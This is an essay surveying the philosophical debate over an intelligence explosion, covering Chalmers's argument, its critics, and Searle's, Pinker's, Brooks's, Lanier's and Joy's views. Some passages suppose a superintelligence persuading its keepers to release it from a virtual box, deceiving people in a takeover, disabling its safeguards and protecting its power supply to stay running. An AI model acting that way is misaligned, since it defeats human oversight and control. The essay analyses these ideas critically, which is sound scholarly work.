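Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" was his name for superintelligence, which he placed at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon afterwards.
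3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon afterwards.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean within decades. Most writers on the singularity expected it much sooner, so his claim was more cautious.

Chalmers defined a defeater as something that stops an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using an ability it already has to create other intelligent systems. Without this restriction, the phrase "absent defeaters" could have made his argument empty, since any prediction comes true unless something prevents it. Defeaters could include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban on the research, or a machine's lack of motivation to build its own replacement. But if well-funded machines tried hard to design better ones and failed because the problem was too difficult, that would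 not count as a defeater, and his argument would be wrong.

Chalmers gave two reasons to accept the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers, including Searle, deny that an emulated brain would have a mind at all. Chalmers disagreed, but he set the dispute aside and measured intelligence only by behaviour, because machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

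The evolutionary argument turned out to be the weaker of the two. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved. Even if evolution produced such beings on just one planet in a trillion, they would find that it had succeeded on theirs. Octopuses, whose cleverness evolved separately, are better evidence, because people would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were clever. Chalmers later relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

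The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sex creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since, as he remarked, better sex does not produce genius babies. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers who had built a human-level system that way could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Emulation is not extendible, because a more accurate emulation of an ordinary person is still an ordinary person. It therefore provides the best argument for the first premise but no direct support for the second. Chalmers admitted this and suggested that emulated researchers on fast hardware would help to find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it makes the second premise depend on a new discovery, not just routine improvement.

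### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's third premise depends on machines continuing to design better machines. To support it, he assumed what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". For example, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than the best its designer could produce. Suppose superintelligence requires 100 times human intelligence. Since $1.1^{49} \approx 107$, the forty-ninth generation would exceed that level. If each generation took six months to build the next, this would take about 25 years.

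Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He thought their design abilities differed fairly little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. So a 10 per cent gain in ability might well produce a next generation that is much more than 10 per cent better.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, showed how easily this reasoning can go wrong. Suppose someone trains a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than her colleagues does not reliably turn out pupils who teach 10 per cent better than her colleagues' pupils, and the limits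 of the human brain would eventually stop the improvement. Chalmers answered that a supporter of the intelligence explosion can argue that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone cannot establish the conclusion, which depends on whether the proportionality thesis is true of machines.

### Keeping the outcome safe

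Chalmers's first safeguard was to give machines the right values. He assumed that they would have goals, though he allowed that this might be anthropomorphism. He wanted the first machines to value human survival and much else that people value, such as peace and justice, so that they would build successors with similar values. He thought a machine that valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence would probably be fatal to people in the long run. He considered emulated or enhanced humans less risky than machines designed from scratch because they would start with human values, though these would include bad ones. But good values could still be lost from one generation of machines to the next. In a crisis, for example, a machine might have to build a powerful successor at once to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right.

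Chalmers also discussed a more hopeful possibility, based on Kant's view that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence makes a machine more rational, an intelligence explosion would produce a morality explosion too. Chalmers was more sympathetic to Hume's separation of reason from values but said he could not be certain.

To slow the process down, designers could make the first machines strongly averse to creating successors, so that people had time to study each generation before allowing the next. They could also keep the early machines inside a virtual world, where they could not act directly on the real one. Chalmers called the perfect version of this a "leakproof singularity" and thought it impossible, for much the same reasons Bostrom later gave against confining an AI to a box. He added that the makers would have to keep out information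 about humans, because a machine could use it to work out how to persuade them to release it. Even then, he thought a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. He recommended virtual worlds only for the early stages, when they might let people observe the machines before dealing with them directly. Today's language models don't meet his condition of keeping out information about humans, because they learn from human writing.

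Goertzel proposed a different safeguard, an "AI Nanny" of slightly more than human intelligence that would prevent anyone from building a more advanced machine until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, someone else would probably have built a more intelligent machine and made it obsolete. Avoiding this would require enormous coordination, and a single project that broke the agreement could ruin the plan.

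### The symposium of 2012

Chalmers's paper drew enough responses to fill two special issues of the journal that published it. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers came up with the plan at a party after a 2010 conference on consciousness in Tucson. They invited philosophers, AI researchers, science-fiction writers and others to comment, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012).

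Chalmers counted 26 contributions. About four, including Hutter's and Kurzweil's, wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely. Another eleven or so, including Shulman and Bostrom's, leaned that way or at least discussed the possibility sympathetically. Three, by Dennett, Hanson and the philosopher Jesse Prinz, were mildly sceptical, and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. These figures add up to 25 because Chalmers left Richard Brown's contribution, which was about consciousness, out of the breakdown.

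The count is a poor measure of expert opinion, since people with strong views on a subject are more likely to write about it. It does show that Chalmers got academics to argue about the singularity, though by his own account only three of the seven thorough sceptics dealt with his arguments in detail.

### Can endless improvement stay below a limit?

One of those three was the AI researcher Drew McDermott of Yale. As Chalmers reports it, McDermott (2012), in *Response to The Singularity by David Chalmers*, objected that machines could go on improving for ever without getting very far. Suppose the first machine improves on its creator by 1/2, the next improves on the first by 1/4, the next by 1/8, and so on. After $n$ generations the total gain is

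$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\dots+\frac{1}{2^n} = 1-\frac{1}{2^n}$$

This is always less than 1. If the creator's intelligence is 1, no machine in the series ever reaches 2, even though each is more intelligent than the one before. Walsh (2016) made the same point in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* and added that most AI systems so far had shown such diminishing returns.

Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition. In the argument, $\delta$ is the gap between the first AI+ and its creator, and a machine is the next in the series only if it exceeds its own creator by at least $\delta$. After $n$ generations the total gain is then at least $n\delta$, which exceeds any given limit if $n$ is large enough. The argument is therefore valid, and McDermott's formal objection fails.

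Even with this definition, Chalmers has to show that machines will keep finding improvements of the required size, as the proportionality thesis says and McDermott doubted. In McDermott's example, $\delta$ is 1/2 and the second machine gains only 1/4, so it does not count and the series ends after one step.

How much the machines can improve depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If the first generation gains 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines will never be more than about 21 per cent better than the people who started the series. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that steps which shrink more slowly, as in $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4$ and so on, add up without limit. Even then, growth may be too slow to matter in practice. If the gains are 10 per cent, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, the machines will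 eventually become 100 times as intelligent as people, but only after about 60 billion billion generations. The paper shows that for intelligence to become infinite in a finite time, the gains must add up to infinity while the times between generations add up to something finite. Chalmers needed only a large, finite gain within decades, but shrinking steps could prevent that too.

Chalmers had another answer in case the steps do shrink. Even if machines never became much more intelligent than people, they could be much faster and far more numerous. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would think roughly 158 million times as fast as they did, and Chalmers thought it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. The example is a little unfair, because much of the Manhattan Project consisted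 of building factories and separating uranium, which nobody could have done in a second however fast they thought. But many dangerous activities, such as breaking into computers, need very little physical work of this kind.

### Computability, bodies and ordinary growth

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to attack the argument. Ordinary computers cannot solve certain problems however long they run, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord argued that a machine with this limit could never create one without it, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that superintelligence does not require exceeding the limit. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all be within it, leaving plenty of room for a machine far more intelligent than Einstein. Bringsjord also held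 that humans already exceed the limit and that AI cannot. Chalmers replied that if natural processes in the brain allow humans to exceed it, engineers might build machines that use the same processes.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on a body and its surroundings, not just on a brain processing symbols. Chalmers accepted this for the sake of argument and replied that people could put the AI in a robot body among other intelligent beings, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. This answers the objection to his premises but creates a problem for his plan to keep AI safe by confining it to a virtual world. Awret reports that Heylighen also expected a machine confined in this way to be much less capable. If intelligence does need rich surroundings, the machine's makers can either provide them and let it learn about the real world, or keep the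 virtual world bare and learn little about how a capable machine would behave.

Hanson made almost the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and economies and cultures develop too, so superintelligence would arrive eventually without an explosion. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the conclusion's time limit. Three points a decade for 300 years is 90 points, which would make an average person a genius by today's standards but would not put anyone as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse. He granted that economic and cultural growth might be more powerful than rising IQ scores, but saw no reason to expect them to produce so large a change within centuries.

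### Dennett and the measurement of intelligence

Dennett wrote mostly about consciousness, though he also remarked that people's dependence on the internet deserved more attention. His only concrete objection to Chalmers's argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it will distort what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion by that measure would still matter enormously.

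That reply is partly fair, but Dennett's objection is stronger than Chalmers allowed. The argument depends on a scale for comparing one generation's gain with the next, and Chalmers had admitted in 2010 that if it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. If a machine's score rises by 10 per cent every generation, the logarithm of that score rises by a smaller and smaller percentage, even though both scales measure the same machine. Chalmers therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence. Those intuitions come from comparing humans with each other and with animals, which is what Dennett was worried about.

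Chalmers had a better defence in a section of his paper that does not rely on the notion of intelligence. He wrote that the argument needs only some ability that helps a system create systems with more of that ability. Programming is an obvious candidate, since a better programmer might write a program that programs better still. *The Singularity, Again*, a blog report on a discussion of his talk, records a suggestion that human intelligence may be a "bag of tricks" that will not explode. Dennett had described the mind in much the same way in 1988. Chalmers's argument also answers this suggestion, because one of the tricks might explode even if intelligence is a bag of them.

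Other abilities would then grow only so far as they depend on programming. Chalmers thought science was more likely than happiness to improve in this way, and left open how many abilities would follow. The question matters for Bostrom's takeover scenario because the machine has to deceive people as well as write software, and it could become excellent at programming while remaining bad at deception.

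### Thorstad and the evidence for growth

Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. Awret's summary suggests that one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, had at least raised the possibility of diminishing returns in design ability. The philosopher David Thorstad eventually took up the thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he granted that machines might approach human intelligence and asked why anyone should expect their intelligence to keep growing so fast after that.

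Thorstad began with the comparison between Turing and the average person. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of machines. It also confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was, Thorstad wrote, but much less capable of designing a computer. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) quotes Walsh accusing Chalmers of a similar confusion, between being able to do a task and being able to improve one's ability to do it. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything at all. These criticisms are convincing. They leave the proportionality thesis with almost no evidence in its favour, though they do not show that it is false.

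Thorstad argues against rapid growth on the grounds that good ideas become harder to find, just as the easiest fish in a pond are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Fast growth in the past is also a poor guide to the future. The world's population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model had it reaching infinity in 2026, but growth has since slowed.

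Harder problems do not rule out an explosion, however, if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad cites an estimate that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, while the chips' capacity doubled about every two years. Over those 21 to 22 doublings, each took on average only about 14 per cent more research than the last. If every doubling of machines' ability also doubled the amount of useful research they did, each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the one before, so progress would accelerate sharply.

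Thorstad has two good reasons to doubt that useful research would grow so easily. First, the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times as fast. The same applies to research that has to wait for new factories or power stations. Second, more computing power has improved performance surprisingly little. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains. The best chips of 2022 had about 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

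In *rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one, and nearly as worrying for safety. In an online exchange about the paper, the co-author imagined a laboratory that could copy a talented engineer called Ava. A hundred copies might do more than a hundred new recruits, because a laboratory that keeps hiring has to settle for less and less talented people. A critic answered that a company full of Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement. Both points are reasonable, and experiments could show which effect is larger. Nobody could run them in 2010, but a laboratory with a capable enough AI system can compare one copy with a hundred.

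Thorstad is also partly arguing against a bolder claim than the one Chalmers made. He notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for what most people mean by an intelligence explosion. That pace would still be fast enough for Chalmers's claim, which requires only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI+.

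The third premise is therefore the most doubtful. The first is only that people will match, within centuries, something that nature has already produced, and the second requires just one modest improvement on it. The third requires dozens of improvements in a row, each about as large as the last, and its main support is a single comparison from the 1940s. Chalmers expected that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a lack of motivation, because people or machines would choose not to build the next generation. On the evidence he gave, it is at least as likely that they would try and find the work too hard. That would rule out AI++ but not AI+, a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human, which could still be dangerous if it ran fast and in many copies.

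## The sceptics: machines without desires pose no such threat

Chalmers set aside whether machines could be conscious, but the American philosopher John Searle thought the warning about superintelligence depended on it. In October 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books and argued that computers have no desires, so they cannot want to harm anyone. Over the next few months several scientists, most of them writing on the website Edge, also called the fear of superintelligence confused. The critics disagreed about computers, however. Searle denied that running a program could ever amount to thinking, while the psychologist Steven Pinker, another of the critics, held that thinking is a kind of computation.

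### Searle and Fitch: computers have no motives of their own

Searle's review relies on a thought experiment he had published in 1980. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an extremely detailed manual. People slip Chinese characters under the door, and he follows the manual to draw other characters and slip them back. His replies convince everyone outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker. The man is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a program works with the shapes of symbols, not their meanings.

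Many critics replied that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, manual included, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the manual and leave the room, and still not know what any character meant.

Searle later argued that computers do not even have symbols of their own. As Preston sets out this argument, nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1, and it represents a digit only relative to someone who treats it that way. A banknote likewise has value only because people accept it, whereas a stomach digests food whatever anyone thinks. Searle considered consciousness a biological process like digestion, and he allowed that an artificial device might produce it if it had the same causal powers as a brain. But he thought no device could get those powers just by running the right program.

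His case against Bostrom then runs as follows:

1. Running a program does not by itself produce consciousness.
2. Without consciousness, a system has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
3. A superintelligent computer would still only be running a program.
4. So it would have no motives, and could not set out on its own to destroy us.

MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes Searle's review at length to rebut it. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly the Singularity Institute, so it had a side in this dispute.) Searle wrote that anyone who fears a maliciously motivated machine must suppose that the malice is real, and that without consciousness "there is no possibility of its being real". Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) picks out a passage in which Searle granted that the right behaviour is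 enough for many purposes, but he did not think it was enough for malice.

Searle's own thought experiment poses a problem for him, because it works only if the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If the characters that came out under the door were orders to sell shares or open the valves of a dam, and people outside carried them out, the effects would be the same whether or not anyone in the room understood the orders. So a lack of understanding cannot make a system safe if the system can still behave exactly like one that understands.

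Searle also found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. So he accepted that a machine without desires could kill everyone if somebody wanted it to. But Wiener's factory owner was ruined by an instruction whose effects he did not want, and MIRI gives a real case of the same kind. In 2012 faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million, although nobody at the firm intended this and the software had no intentions.

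The biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch agreed with Searle that the meaning in a computer comes from its users, but he also specified what he thought computers lack. In *Nano-Intentionality*, Fitch (2015) argued that living cells respond to events by rearranging their own molecules. An amoeba changes shape to engulf a bacterium, and a neuron grows new branches in response to the activity around it. A person who remembers Fitch's essay tomorrow will do so because some of her neurons have changed shape. Fitch thought this process connects thoughts to the world and that it cannot occur in a rigid silicon chip.

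The physical difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter so much. When Samuel's checkers program changed its own weightings, the machine stored them as physical changes in its memory, which altered how it played. Fitch needs to explain why a new branch on a neuron can carry meaning but a new charge in a memory cell can't. He did accept that somebody might eventually build a computer with the property he described.

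### Pinker and the screwdriver: intelligence is not ambition

On 14 November 2014 Edge published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, *The Myth of AI*, and eighteen scientists and writers commented on it. Several argued against positions that Bostrom did not hold. The physicist Lee Smolin, for example, complained that the alarm was only a prediction from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. MIRI replied in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that neither it nor Bostrom had argued that way, and that both expected human-level AI later than most leading AI researchers did.

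Pinker's comment was more serious, and he expanded it the following year in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015). He accepted that machines could have beliefs and motives, since he regarded motivation as "a kind of feedback and control", but he objected to the motives people imagined for them. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal comes from somewhere else. Some humans want to dominate others because natural selection shaped our species of primate that way, he argued, and expecting the same of a machine projects "alpha-male psychology" onto it.

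Another contributor to Edge drew the same conclusion, arguing that people should picture a thinking machine as a powerful and versatile screwdriver rather than as a faster version of themselves. Nobody worries that advanced screwdrivers will overthrow their owners. Evolution gave humans the desire to win and to control others, but a machine has no such history and has only the "wants" that people build into it.

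The charge of projection is fair for some earlier warnings, such as Vinge's story of the prisoner. But Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as MIRI pointed out, and Bostrom did not assume that a machine would enjoy power. His paperclip machine takes control because control lets it make more paperclips. The screwdriver comparison also fails, because a screwdriver never chooses how to drive a screw, while people would build a superintelligence to find methods they had not thought of.

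Pinker also considered a machine so good at one of its goals, such as acquiring energy, that it disregarded human safety. He said this could happen only if AI arrived faster than engineers could design precautions. Engineers already build safeguards into table saws and food processors, and he thought they would have plenty of time to do the same for machines that improve slowly. That is reasonable if takeoff is slow, but an advanced AI, unlike a table saw, might work out how to get round its safeguards. Pinker asked why a machine would want to disable them, and the obvious answer is that it might do its job better without them.

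### Russell's reply and what a goal requires

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, commented on the Edge discussion after most of the others. In the central passage, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* reproduces, he wrote that the main concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions, meaning those that score well on the objective the designers specified. He argued that this objective may not match what people value, and that a capable system will try to keep running and acquire resources to achieve it.

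Russell gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble. If a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose a program divides 100 units of river water between a farm, which gets $x$, and a wetland, which gets $y$. The harvest grows with $\sqrt{x}$, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the objective counts only the harvest, the program still gives the farm all 100 units, because even the last unit increases the harvest.

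Now suppose the designers remember the wetland but give it only a tenth of the weight it deserves. The program maximises

$$\sqrt{x} + 0.1\sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y = 100$$

The best choice is $y = 0.01x$, which leaves the wetland about one unit of water, compared with 50 under equal weights. An ordinary spreadsheet can make this calculation without any hostility towards wetlands. The mistake does little harm while a person checks the answer before opening the sluices, but a more capable system would control more variables.

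In a 2015 essay for Edge, Russell wrote that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. He proposed that machines learn what people value by watching what they do. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would learn that she wants coffee in some circumstances, without coming to want coffee itself. He admitted that this would be hard, because people are inconsistent and weak-willed. *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) quotes a 2019 book in which he wrote, of Hollywood's conscious, hateful machines, that "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters".

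Bostrom thought a machine could have a goal in his sense without having desires in Searle's. In a footnote that MIRI quotes, he made no assumption about whether a superintelligence would have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, because this seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Searle had insisted that Deep Blue did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of playing. MIRI replied that someone trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue would care which outcomes the machine tends to bring about and how good it is at bringing them about, not whether it met a definition of "chess player".

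MIRI suggested that "goals" could be shorthand for those outcomes. That definition is a little too weak to support Bostrom's argument. Deep Blue had a goal in this sense, yet it would never have stopped an engineer from unplugging it in the middle of a game, even though it could not win without power. It searched only chess positions, which did not include the plug. To predict that a machine will protect its power supply, we have to assume that it represents the wider world, including itself and the plug, and chooses actions by comparing their consequences there. No machine in 2014 came close to meeting this demanding requirement in general. But the requirement concerns information and planning, so a machine could meet it without feeling anything.

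Searle could have argued instead that nothing unconscious could plan that well. MIRI admitted that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. Together with his view of programs, this claim would mean that no program could become superintelligent, which would answer Bostrom directly. But it would also mean that no manual could make the Chinese room work, and Searle's most famous argument assumes that one could.

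### Brooks and Dreyfus: the machines are not good enough

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued mainly that no one was close to building such a machine. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could help a machine recognise a cat but gave it no intentions. He argued that an evil machine would have to understand people's goals and behaviour well enough to outwit them, and he thought building one would probably take centuries.

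Brooks offered the Roomba as perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around rearranged furniture, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer pick up the sound of dirt in the airflow. Yet it treats a person like any other obstacle. Brooks meant this as reassurance, and it shows that a Roomba could not plot against anyone. It also shows that a machine can pursue a task without taking any account of people. A Roomba is harmless because it is small and weak. A machine as strong as a bulldozer that treated people the same way would be dangerous even without malice.

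Brooks is more convincing about Bostrom's takeover story, because a machine that has to deceive and hire people needs a detailed grasp of how they behave. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) explained why observers kept overestimating how close machines were to having it. A program that labels a photograph "a baby with a stuffed toy" performs as well as a person on that picture. But Brooks said the same program might also label a grotesque collage of eyes and feet a baby, and it could not tell a robot where to hold the baby's bottle. What Brooks called "performance" is roughly what Dennett called "competence", so the two made much the same point while using "competence" to mean different things.

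Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, had been making a similar complaint since the 1960s. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI to alchemy and joked that by its researchers' standards the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. Early programs did well on small, well-defined problems, and researchers assumed that larger versions would handle real ones. Dreyfus thought they would fail because people do not handle everyday situations by following rules. A person who walks into a kitchen sees at once what matters for making breakfast, while a program with a million facts about kitchens has to work out which are relevant.

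Dreyfus was right about much of that research. Conitzer writes that methods that had impressed everyone on toy examples did not scale, and that funding then dried up in what researchers called an AI winter. In a 2012 paper, Dreyfus applied the lesson to the singularity, arguing that limited early success is no basis for predicting final success, just as climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky. Sceptics have been wrong too. A chess program beat Dreyfus in 1967, two years after he had mocked the standard of such programs. Conitzer adds that most researchers dismissed the work that led to deep learning before it began to produce results.

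Past failures are therefore a reason to doubt confident forecasts, including Brooks's forecast that the danger is centuries away. Kaj Sotala, whose study of failed AI predictions Brooks had cited, noticed that Brooks went straight from saying that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive to telling everybody to relax. Russell recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

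### Lanier: the people behind the machine

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) objected to the story that engineers are creating a new form of life that will surpass humans and take over. He did not object to the algorithms themselves, and had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its face recognition. He thought a real artificial intelligence would probably be less of a threat than the fake one in the story.

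Lanier's main example was automatic translation. Researchers spent about three decades looking for a compact set of rules that would turn one language into another, and failed. In the 1990s a team at IBM and others found that a program could produce usable results by matching new text, phrase by phrase, with a huge stock of existing human translations. Because slang and current events keep changing, companies have to collect fresh examples from translators every day, and Lanier said they did so without the translators' knowledge and without paying them. The finished service looks like a clever machine, and translators' incomes fall as if it had made them obsolete, although it cannot work without them.

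Lanier compared this to religions in which people laboured for a god and a priesthood kept the proceeds. Anyone who says that translators are "helping the AI" overlooks the company that owns it. He saw a similar illusion in Netflix's recommendations, which distracted customers from how few films they could stream. Once a system has shaped what people choose, its owners can no longer tell whether it is measuring their tastes or manipulating them.

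This argument about money and power is good, and would remain so if machines became much more intelligent, but it is weaker against Bostrom. Lanier asked his audience to imagine cheap, 3-D printed drones that kill people, and said it makes no difference whether terrorists or a program sends them. He argued that the danger comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the software. That is sensible advice about drones, but a government can restrict a weapon only after somebody has thought of it. MIRI answered that actuators are not why humans rule the planet, and a machine that could earn money and hire people would not need any particular device.

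### Where Dennett parts from them

Dennett agreed with these critics that the machines of 2014 did not understand what they were doing, but he thought understanding consisted of many competences and did not need the special ingredient that Searle and Fitch required. Searle said Deep Blue could not literally play chess, but Dennett was willing to credit it with a minimal kind of belief and purpose.

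If Searle was right, his reassurance was permanent, because a computer could pass every test of understanding and still understand nothing. Dennett could offer only temporary reassurance, because in his view a machine that passed enough of these tests would understand, and nothing in principle would then stop it from having purposes of its own. He was calm about superintelligence because he thought it was far off and that people need not build it.

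Dennett's warning about a nearer danger, misplaced trust in machines, had wider support, even among people who rejected his whole theory of mind. Fitch feared that people would hand their responsibilities to systems that "neither know nor care what they are computing about", and expected a catastrophic failure of interconnected machines rather than an uprising. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which supported Searle's position, also warned that the more immediate danger was that people would treat computers as agents.

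### Which claims could anyone test?

The psychologist Gary Marcus made some of the most easily tested claims. In *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, Marcus (2015) saw no reason in principle why silicon could not think, but listed things no machine could yet do, such as writing an essay that would pass a first-year university composition class or passing a science exam for thirteen-year-olds. Language models can now do both. Brooks's collage of baby parts is an equally clear test. His prediction that the best AI of the mid-2040s might have "the intentionality of a lizard" is harder to score because there is no agreed way to measure a lizard's intentionality.

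Engineers could also test Pinker's claim that a machine without a drive to dominate has no reason to disable its safeguards. They could give a system a harmless task, put a safeguard in its way and see what the system does. Researchers now run experiments of this kind on language models. The hypothesis of an intelligence explosion is much harder to test. Conitzer reports that when Bostrom addressed an AI conference in 2016, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich asked what experiments could check it.

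Lanier's claim that human work lies behind AI can be tested one task at a time by removing the human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person from the rules alone. A system could not learn translation this way, because whether a translation is right depends entirely on how people use the two languages.

Researchers can confirm under a microscope that neurons change shape, but Fitch would have to name a task that a rigid chip cannot perform to make his conclusion about meaning testable. No test of behaviour could check Searle's claim, because the man in the room always gives the right answer. Pinker suggested that he would take machine consciousness seriously if a robot, unprompted, asked why it had subjective experiences. Searle could reply that the man's manual might contain that question too. This objection applies in practice to a program trained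 on human writing, because people have written that question thousands of times.

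## The public alarms of 2000 and 2014

Long before he reviewed Bostrom's book, Searle heard Ray Kurzweil predict that people were going to become robots or merge with them. They were in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998 with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Searle answered that Kurzweil's prediction couldn't come true because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy was not reassured, and in April 2000 he published a long warning in the magazine Wired. People argued about it for months, but it led to no research programme or treaty. A similar alarm raised by Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others in 2014 led within two years to research grants and a new company, OpenAI.

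### Joy's case for giving up research

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), Joy wrote that he was most troubled by one passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, part of which Kurzweil had given him before publication. The passage describes people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until society is too complex for humans to run without them and "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy then discovered that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, which is close to Butler's.

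Joy's own argument was mainly about self-replication. He thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies because their products could copy themselves, whereas "a bomb is blown up only once". If a tiny machine and all its copies could each make one copy an hour, there would be about a trillion ($2^{40}$) after forty hours. Building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large organisation. Joy expected that a small group, or even one person, would soon need only the right knowledge to do comparable damage.

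Intelligent robots were one of three self-replicating technologies in Joy's argument. Until 1999, he had assumed that progress in computing would slow around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics then persuaded him that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought this would make an intelligent robot possible, and that a robot able to make improved copies of itself would soon follow. After twenty years of trying to make software reliable, with limited success, he doubted that engineers would get such a machine right.

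Joy considered two ways of escaping the danger and rejected both. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and a shield of defensive nanomachines might malfunction and attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant that people would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, followed by the international convention of 1972. To check that companies were complying, inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would have to swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

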